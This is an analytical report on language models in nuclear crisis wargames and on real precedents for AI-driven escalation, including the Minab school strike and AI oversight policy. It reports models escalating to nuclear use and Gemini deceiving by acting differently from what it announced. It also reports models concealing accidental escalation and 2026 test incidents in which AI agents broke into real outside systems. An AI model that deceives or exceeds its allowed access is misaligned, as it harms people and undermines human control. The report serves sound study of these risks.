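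"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated in some way, and most did so even when the simulation began without an incident. The simulated nations often armed in response to each other, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict.

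The instructions described some nations as wanting to change the world order, so the peaceful opening was less neutral than it sounds. The same AI model also played every nation in a run, so a model that was quick to escalate faced only copies of itself. There was no cautious side to offset it, as there could be in the earlier model of two alert systems.

Lamparth and colleagues had language models play the Hoover Institution's game about the ship defences that fire by mistake. The models could be more aggressive than the human experts, and their choices shifted considerably when the scenario changed. Computers seem to have had a similar effect on wargames before language models existed. Both teams cite research by Emery (2021) on computer-assisted games in which play became more "rational" but nuclear use more common. One suggested reason is that the programs left out harms of war that are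 hard to put into numbers.

Developers replaced all these models long ago, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But later researchers kept the basic method of giving a model a crisis and a list of actions.

### A nuclear crisis with 30 options

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer and more demanding game with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. He based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 nuclear warheads but only 16 army divisions, while the other has 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

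Both sides move at the same time. In each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts the other side's next move. It then announces what it intends to do and chooses its actual move, which may be different.

The options form a 30-step ladder adapted from Herman Kahn's. Eight are ways of giving in, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their positions before the crisis. Eleven more stop short of nuclear weapons. The last ten run from hinting at nuclear use to destroying the enemy's capital and cities. The models receive only a verbal description of each option, not its numerical value, which ranges from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war).

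The side that chooses the higher option generally gains territory, and it gains more when the gap between the two choices is larger. A side that gets five points ahead wins at once. The program also adds accidents. Whenever a model chooses a nuclear option, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that its action moves one to three steps up the ladder, and only that model is told that this was a mistake.

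Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the players knew about, though half of those games ended well before it because one side won.

### What the 95 per cent counts

The study became famous for a figure of 95 per cent, which led to headlines such as Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Payne uses the figure in one place for the share of games in which both sides at least hinted at using nuclear weapons, and in another for the share with "tactical nuclear use", which Payne defines as any choice with a value of 450 or more. Both shares could be 20 out of 21 games, which is 95 per cent.

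The second count could include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because some threats rank above a limited nuclear strike. The strike has a value of 450, while a threat to destroy the enemy's cities has a value of 850 and a final warning 950. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such threats when the nuclear threshold had not been crossed, so the share of games with an actual nuclear attack may be somewhat lower than 95 per cent.

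The results for each model are more informative. Each played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table converts Payne's percentages into counts.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear hint or more (125+) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| "Tactical use" or more (450+) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat against cities or more (850+) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
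| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Of the three all-out attacks, only Gemini's was deliberate. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, but the accident rule turned both into all-out attacks.

The program's random accident rule took effect at least once in 18 of the 21 games, or 86 per cent. The Jerusalem Post misread this figure too, reporting that the models' aggressive impulses contributed to unintended escalation in 86 per cent of the simulations.

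### Three styles of play

Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk". Its mild actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. Once it chose nuclear options, it usually went further than it had announced. It won all six of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, and it never chose all-out nuclear war.

Gemini was the "madman". Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, and its written reasoning described this unpredictability as a tool. The approach didn't work very well, since Gemini won four games against the other models and lost eight.

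GPT-5.2 behaved so differently with and without a deadline that Payne compares it to Jekyll and Hyde. Without one, it announced restraint, practised it and lost all four games against the other models. It kept predicting that its opponents would hold back, and they came to treat further escalation as safe. With a deadline, it won six of eight games. The median of its highest choices rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning).

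In one of these games, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini with the deadline at turn 20. GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced, and Gemini cited this habit when it predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out war.

It is hard to tell how much of this change the deadline caused, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the players read that their government faces destruction and that "all options must be considered". In another, they read that success requires decisive nuclear action. A model that follows its instructions will be more aggressive in such a game, even without a deadline.

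One of the deadline stories has lower stakes, a contest over mineral deposits, but GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games there. The rules explain a good deal of this. The game ends after turn 15, and whoever holds more territory then gets all the minerals. The loser has no chance to retaliate, whereas in a real war it would still have its missiles. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the last turn included the phrase "no future turn to recover".

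The deadline effect still matters for the collision stories, in which a deadline puts pressure on leaders and leaves them no time to question the advice they get. Payne's games suggest that the advice itself may also change when a known deadline leaves one last chance to act. A ministry that tested a model only in slow crises could miss this change.

### The options nobody used

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight ways of giving in. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. One suggested explanation is that training teaches models to escalate but not to give in. Another is that models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

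The rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that concedes while its opponent attacks loses more territory than one that stands still, and territory decides who wins. The stories also include repeated warnings to the players that backing down will bring defections, challenges or collapse. People might not have conceded much under those conditions either, but none played this game, so there are no human results to compare with the models'.

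The rules are a less convincing explanation for what happened after accidents. A model that had escalated by mistake could say so in its next public statement, and its instructions invited it to consider doing so, but none did. Some reasoned that the mistake might usefully make them look reckless. Their opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Similarly, nobody in the written scenarios explains a stray drone or a sunken submarine. In a game full of bluffing, though, an opponent would have had little reason to believe an apology.

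Threats rarely worked, and the other side de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves of any kind. A model with this record would be a poor adviser to a government that hoped to end a crisis by frightening its rival, unless the government knew that the rival would probably respond with a threat of its own.

### Blaming the books or the rules

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) call it a "category error" to treat contests between language models as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgment, particularly how and why people decide, so a game without people can teach researchers about language models but very little about how a war between human governments would go. Payne largely agrees that the study's value lies in what it reveals about the models, but also hopes to use the models to explore crises once researchers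 know where their reasoning differs from people's.

Panda and Reddie are not surprised that models escalate, given what they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to stop a war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private meetings. Language models are trained on the public statements but not on records of those meetings. Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about restraint, partly so that future models can learn from it.

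It is plausible that models escalate because of the books they were trained on, though proponents of this explanation admit that it is uncertain. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 had the same training when it played without a deadline, and it gave in to its opponents.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that the game causes the escalation. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. At first the players set their own goals, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. In a third version they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and Red and Blue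 ended up in a nuclear exchange.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could describe any move they liked, while Payne's had to choose from a menu, and they say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing the goals and the menu separately. Those runs would cost little and settle much of the argument.

If they turn out to be right, the result will be only partly reassuring, because escalation that appears when somebody states an objective could well appear in real use. A government that asks for advice in a crisis has goals, and many governments would type something like "resolve this dispute on our terms."

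League and Dawson also noticed that a model may repeat history instead of reasoning about the current game. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. Running such a game a thousand times would not show whether invading was sensible, because France would invade every time. A model might similarly repeat Cold War thinking in a nuclear crisis, and this would be much harder to notice.

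### The same question five times

In August 2026 Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision software, published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. They varied which country was making the decision and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis questions, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

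Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the country a model came from was a poor guide to its answers.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the same inconsistency when models wrote their own answers. Rewording a question, or just asking it again, changed the decision.

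The leaders in the collision stories act on a single recommendation. If their systems resembled these models, an aide could have asked the same question five times in about a minute and perhaps shown the president that the recommendation kept changing. Even if all five answers agreed, the advice could still be bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on crisis questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

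The choice of country affected the models' advice more than alarming language did. In otherwise identical crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, because some may reflect real policy. In a sample of answers for China, for example, a quarter mentioned the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

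The list of responses left out options that real advisers can propose, such as a private message, a call to an ally or a request for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" in a small follow-up, the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Nobody has put the questions to human experts, so it is hard to judge whether threatening nuclear force in a fifth of crises is reckless or roughly what experts would suggest.

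### Fewer launches in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests whether the language of a question changes the answer. It uses a much simpler game, in which a model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, against Beta, which has none. The two are competing for an invented resource, and the model makes only the last move. Launching destroys Beta and wins the game, and Beta cannot retaliate. The instructions tell the model that its leaders expect to win, and never mention civilians or ethics.

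Touchent had nine models play the game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each combination of language and situation. The table lists the share of runs in which each model launched, for four of the nine.

| Model | Alpha losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Alpha winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
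| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The Claude models were much more restrained in Japanese, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was somewhat more restrained. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language. Changing the language can also make a launch more likely. When Alpha was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of runs in English but in every run in French and Portuguese.

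To find out why, Touchent kept the question in English and told Claude Sonnet to write its reasoning in Japanese. The model launched 37 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when told to reason in English, so the language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. But in the main experiment, with the same English question and no instruction about reasoning, Claude Sonnet had launched only 40 per cent of the time. Adding one sentence telling it to analyse the problem in English more than doubled the rate, about as large an effect as switching the reasoning from English to Japanese.

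Claude Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese often brought up lives and moral costs that the question hadn't mentioned. In English too, it launched less often when its reasoning used moral words. When Alpha was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 English runs with moral words and in 11 of the 17 without them. Touchent suggests that everyday Japanese vocabulary carries the memory of the atomic bombings. That may be right, although the models never mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and nobody outside the companies can check the models' training data.

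The launch rates themselves are little cause for alarm. Touchent presented the task as an academic board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Launching in a game with no real victims is a bit like taking a piece in chess. The experiment is better evidence of how easily wording can change a recommendation. Two allies who asked the same system the same question in different languages might get opposite advice.

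### An AI plays Russia

Models can also play an opponent for people to practise against. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, which played Russia. The game's crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

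The AI playing Russia never threatened to use nuclear weapons and kept its actions short of open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, complained to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The NATO players split over whether to keep pushing, and found the AI's mix of pressure and deniability realistic.

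Four experts on Russia who reviewed the game thought the AI was too sensible. One remarked that its logic and moderation are not always associated with the Kremlin. The experts thought the real leadership swings between restraint and sudden, disproportionate moves, and treats a crisis as a game of chicken.

The caution came at least partly from the instructions, which told the model to subtract points for the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home, and gave no guidance on Vladimir Putin's temperament. Wolfe recommends adding triggers, such as humiliation, that would make a future version take bigger risks. A designer can evidently make the AI's Russia more cautious or more aggressive by editing the instructions, so its behaviour is no evidence of what Moscow would do.

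The model also made factual errors. It cited a convention to justify a "safety zone" around the platform, but the convention doesn't provide for one. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. The Latvian attaché caught the first error during play. A similar error in advice to a real government might go unnoticed if nobody present knew the convention.

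### One model, very different results

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these tests, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Test | What decides success | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Territory, over up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 times it played a side |
| Payne, deadline | Territory on a known last turn | 8 of 8 times it played a side |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing; the model recommends an option | Under 2% of answers |
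| Touchent | Winning on a single move, with no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

The first two rows count whole games and include high-level threats, while the others count single answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But a fixed attitude to nuclear weapons could hardly explain all four. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options most often when the rules made them a way to win with little fear of the consequences, and hardly ever when the question set no condition for winning.

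These experiments measure how one version of a model behaves in one game under one set of instructions. None has linked this behaviour to the advice a model would give in a real crisis, or to what a leader would do with that advice. AI Frontiers objects that no real AI holds the position that models hold in these studies. It cites an American defence law for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and the agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to reading Payne's results as a forecast, but a weaker one to the collision stories, in which the programs have no such authority and people follow their advice.

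Researchers could test those stories by giving teams of officials an AI adviser, varying its advice and the time they have to decide, and counting how often they follow the advice. Parts of this already exist. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes wargames in which intelligence officers work with AI assistants, though the purpose of the games is to try out the tools.

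Any results would need regular updating. Payne expected newer models to replace the three in the study soon, and developers have since released stronger ones. A defence ministry would also add its own instructions, documents and software to whichever model it bought, and the finished system may behave quite differently from the model alone. Jensen and colleagues therefore want independent testers to check each finished system.

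## Has anything like this happened?

Most steps in the plot these scenarios share have some real precedent. Uncrewed craft have strayed across borders, warning computers have given false alarms of nuclear attack, and automated weapons have killed the wrong people. But there is no known case in which one of these steps led to the next until two states were at war.

*Artificial Escalation* begins with a stray uncrewed craft, a shootdown and a failure to communicate. Almost the same thing happened in early 2023, but China responded with protests. A Chinese balloon had drifted across the United States. Beijing called it a weather balloon that had blown off course, and Washington called it a spy balloon. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February, and the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart the same day. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance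 drone, President Trump prepared to strike back but cancelled the attack, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

False nuclear alarms are a harder test than these two cases, in which leaders had hours or days to think and no computer warning that an attack was minutes away.

### Warnings of attacks that never came

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker that received the data, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was false. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently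 mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

The machine gave a false warning, and Petrov rejected it. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have rejected the warning too, so the claim that he alone prevented a war is too strong.

Petrov had reason to doubt his warning, because the attack on his screen made no strategic sense. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a more plausible attack, a full-scale Soviet strike, after data from an exercise got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false reports of missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines. In January 1995 Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research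 rocket for a possible missile because Norway's notice of the launch had never reached them, and the alarm got as far as President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

Warning systems do fail, as they do in the plot, but in these cases people did not accept the warning. They could usually compare it with a second source that did not share the fault. In *Artificial Escalation*, a cyberweapon and false data corrupt several sources at once, which removes that safeguard but requires more to go wrong than a single false alarm does.

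Four harmless alarms are also a small sample. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance of a launch (an invented figure), there would still have been about an 81 per cent chance that none led to a launch (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

### An alert that nobody matched

The plot also depends on each side responding to the other's preparations with more of its own. The closest case came six weeks after Petrov's alarm, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

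Software played a small part in Moscow's fears. In 1990, a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a Soviet computer model that compared Soviet and American strength using about 40,000 items of data. Soviet spies abroad also had orders to report signs of a coming attack. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. The board later called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he did not know how seriously Moscow might be taking the exercise. In the model of two alert systems, his response had a gain of zero, and the spiral ended. A program like EARS would probably have reported the Soviet aircraft as a threat. A system like TLDR, with permission to match the other side's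 alert level, would not have consulted Perroots before raising American readiness.

### Air defences that killed friendly pilots

Patriot, an American air-defence system, can detect and classify targets. In automatic mode, it can also fire at them while its crew only watches. It shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the human role differed each time.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile attacking the battery's radar. The crew received no identification signal from the aircraft and had no direct link to their headquarters, which could see more of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Nearly the same thing happens in the collision stories, except that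 a government accepts the bad advice instead of a missile crew.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit killed the pilot of an American F/A-18, though nobody had decided to fire. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit wrongly detected an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case it was real. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The accident is a good reason to distrust the rule in *Artificial Escalation* that lets TLDR ready missile defences without approval, because in 2003 readying the launchers was enough to make them fire.

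The victims were allies, so neither accident could easily have widened the war. An accident that kills the other side's people is more dangerous, but it doesn't always lead to escalation. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran did not attack the United States in return, and within three weeks it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

### A thousand targets in a day

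Maven, the software that American forces used in the Iran war of 2026, is the nearest real equivalent to the advisers in the stories. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans, and it uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Unlike EARS and AMAS, which recommend starting a war, Maven helps to fight one.

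The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared targets before the war began, however, and the fullest account of how they prepared them is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. In it, officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

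One of the first day's targets was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Military Times reports at least 168 deaths.

The error began long before the war. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American database still listed it as a military site. By 2017, walls separated the school from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery, which did not show the school.

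The site went into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. People were supposed to check it after that, but nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one.

### What part did AI play at Minab?

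Former military officials told Semafor, in remarks repeated by Military Times, that humans and stale data were to blame, not AI. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought the missile had gone to the coordinates it was given. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said humans kept final authority over what to hit. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that no reporting shows an AI choosing the school by itself.

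Officials involved in the inquiry still list over-reliance on AI among the causes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. If they checked less as a result, they made what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission.

These accounts are compatible. The false information came from people, and the software quickly passed it on to staff who may have believed the software had checked it. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and it has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. So such a check was possible, although this doesn't prove the earlier version malfunctioned.

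The effect of the speed is harder to judge. A slow campaign with the same database could have hit the same school, but people would have had more time to check a recent photograph. The hurry also came partly from the White House, which had demanded an overwhelming assault. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so most of what is known about Maven's role comes from anonymous officials.

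### Has AI widened a war?

Nobody has shown that AI widened the Iran war or any other war. That would take evidence that a government chose to launch an attack, open a new front or use a heavier weapon because of an AI system's output or action. The Minab strike was a terrible error in a war that leaders had already decided to fight, and Bloomberg's account does not connect it to any later decision to escalate.

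There is a better case that AI made the opening assault larger. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first day and enabled the pace of the attack. Pentagon planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. If other governments conclude that AI makes such a blow possible, they may be more tempted to strike first in a crisis, like the overconfident teams in Schneider's wargame. But this possible effect on future wars doesn't show that Maven changed the decision to start this one.

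### Tests that reached real systems

The closest parallel to the fictional cyberweapon came from AI companies in the summer of 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

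Other companies had similar accidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, as CNN reported in August. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

The real incidents resemble *Artificial Escalation* mostly in that the testers, like China's commanders in the story, didn't realise which other systems the AI could reach. In both cases, the AI did roughly what it had been asked to do, but in the wrong place. The incidents also suggest that discouraging an agent from entering a network is a weak safeguard if its access isn't blocked, because a model that misjudges where it is may not know that a restriction applies.

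The developers discovered and disclosed these incidents, whereas the Chinese commanders in the scenario never realise what their weapon has done. The incidents also happened in company tests rather than in a military operation during a crisis, and nothing in the disclosures suggests that a model came near a nuclear command network. They make it more believable that an AI agent could stray, but they are poor evidence about whether it could get into one of those networks.

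An older case shows how governments may respond when a real cyberweapon spreads beyond its target. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released destructive software, known as NotPetya, against Ukraine. The software, which contained no AI, spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. Western governments took about eight months to blame Russia publicly, and the United States responded with sanctions. This mild response is only partly reassuring, because an intrusion into nuclear command would alarm Washington much more than the loss of a shipping company's computers.

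### Promises about the launch decision

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and it neither provided for inspections nor defined control. Neither government has publicly withdrawn it, and the United States restated its own commitment to keeping a human in the loop in May 2026. But the statement covers only the final decision, and in the collision stories it is the advice leading up to that decision that goes wrong.

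The American defence act for 2025 has the same gap. Section 1638, available in full in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the section to the policy that Biden and Xi had endorsed. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. But the section bans no system and sets no penalty. It also supports AI that would strengthen early-warning networks, and it has no rule about software that advises the President before the decision.

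A real ban has made some progress in the US Senate. The Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill would. The committee's bill would also require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they selected their targets, which Johnson's fictional investigators lacked. A vote to open debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July. Debate had still not begun when the House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

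The Pentagon has meanwhile been loosening its restrictions. In January 2026 Hegseth told it to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Liang describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them.

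### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that contain AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine states with nuclear weapons.

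Governments that had promised human control voted against the resolution, probably in part because it covers the whole command system, while their promises concern the decision to use the weapons. The US government was also hostile to international rules in general. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed it in 2025, objecting that it could lead to "a global governance regime". The nuclear resolution isn't legally binding, and the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes it as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

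That divide was just as visible in 2026. India, a nuclear-armed state that didn't vote against the resolution, told the UN in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026). All nine, including India, stayed away from the treaty conference (ETV Bharat, *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు*, 2026).

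Talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly too. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed to work towards an accord by 2028, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). They left open whether the accord would be binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding accord, and any one of them could have blocked the agreement because the talks run by consensus.

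### What is already in nuclear command

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) is the best public account of AI in American NC3. It draws on a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, who agreed that AI was already in parts of the system, mainly early warning and signals processing. Much of this is older, rule-based software that combines data from several command centres. The participants thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, but it was unclear whether it was considering language models. Much of the network was too old to run modern AI.

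They knew of no American guidance for deciding which uses of AI were acceptable. They also questioned the common argument that AI gives leaders more time to decide by speeding up analysis. Leaders might instead decide faster, which would speed up the whole crisis.

Much less is public about China. The Pentagon's reports to Congress say that China is developing the ability to launch on warning, which is its policy in *Artificial Escalation*. That would give its leaders less time to decide, whether or not they used AI.

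The nearest thing to an automatic launch system is Russia's Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", which dates from the 1980s. It was designed to detect signs of a nuclear attack and check whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it would give officers in a protected bunker the means to order a launch. By most accounts, those officers would then decide in the leadership's place whether to launch, so the system is not fully automatic. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Of the five oldest nuclear powers, only Russia has not publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

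### The plot and the record

In this table, "seen" means the step has happened between rival states, and "partly seen" means something important was missing, such as AI, a rival state or a decision by national leaders.

| Step of the plot | Nearest real case | Seen? |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous incident, often involving an uncrewed craft | Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | Seen |
| A warning system reports an attack that isn't happening | Soviet satellites, 1983; NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Seen |
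| One side's automatic preparations look like hostile intent | Able Archer 83, in which people ordered the preparations | Partly seen |
| Alerts on each side keep setting off more on the other | Able Archer 83, which stopped when Perroots advised against a response | Not seen |
| An AI agent or cyberweapon strays into nuclear command | Company tests of 2026 and NotPetya, neither known to have reached nuclear command | Partly seen |
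| An automated weapon kills the other side's people without an order to fire | Patriot and the American F/A-18, 2003 | Partly seen |
| Leaders accept a system's bad advice under time pressure | Patriot crew and the Tornado, 2003; target staff before Minab, 2026 | Partly seen |
| Nobody answers the hotline | China's defence minister after the balloon shootdown, 2023 | Seen |
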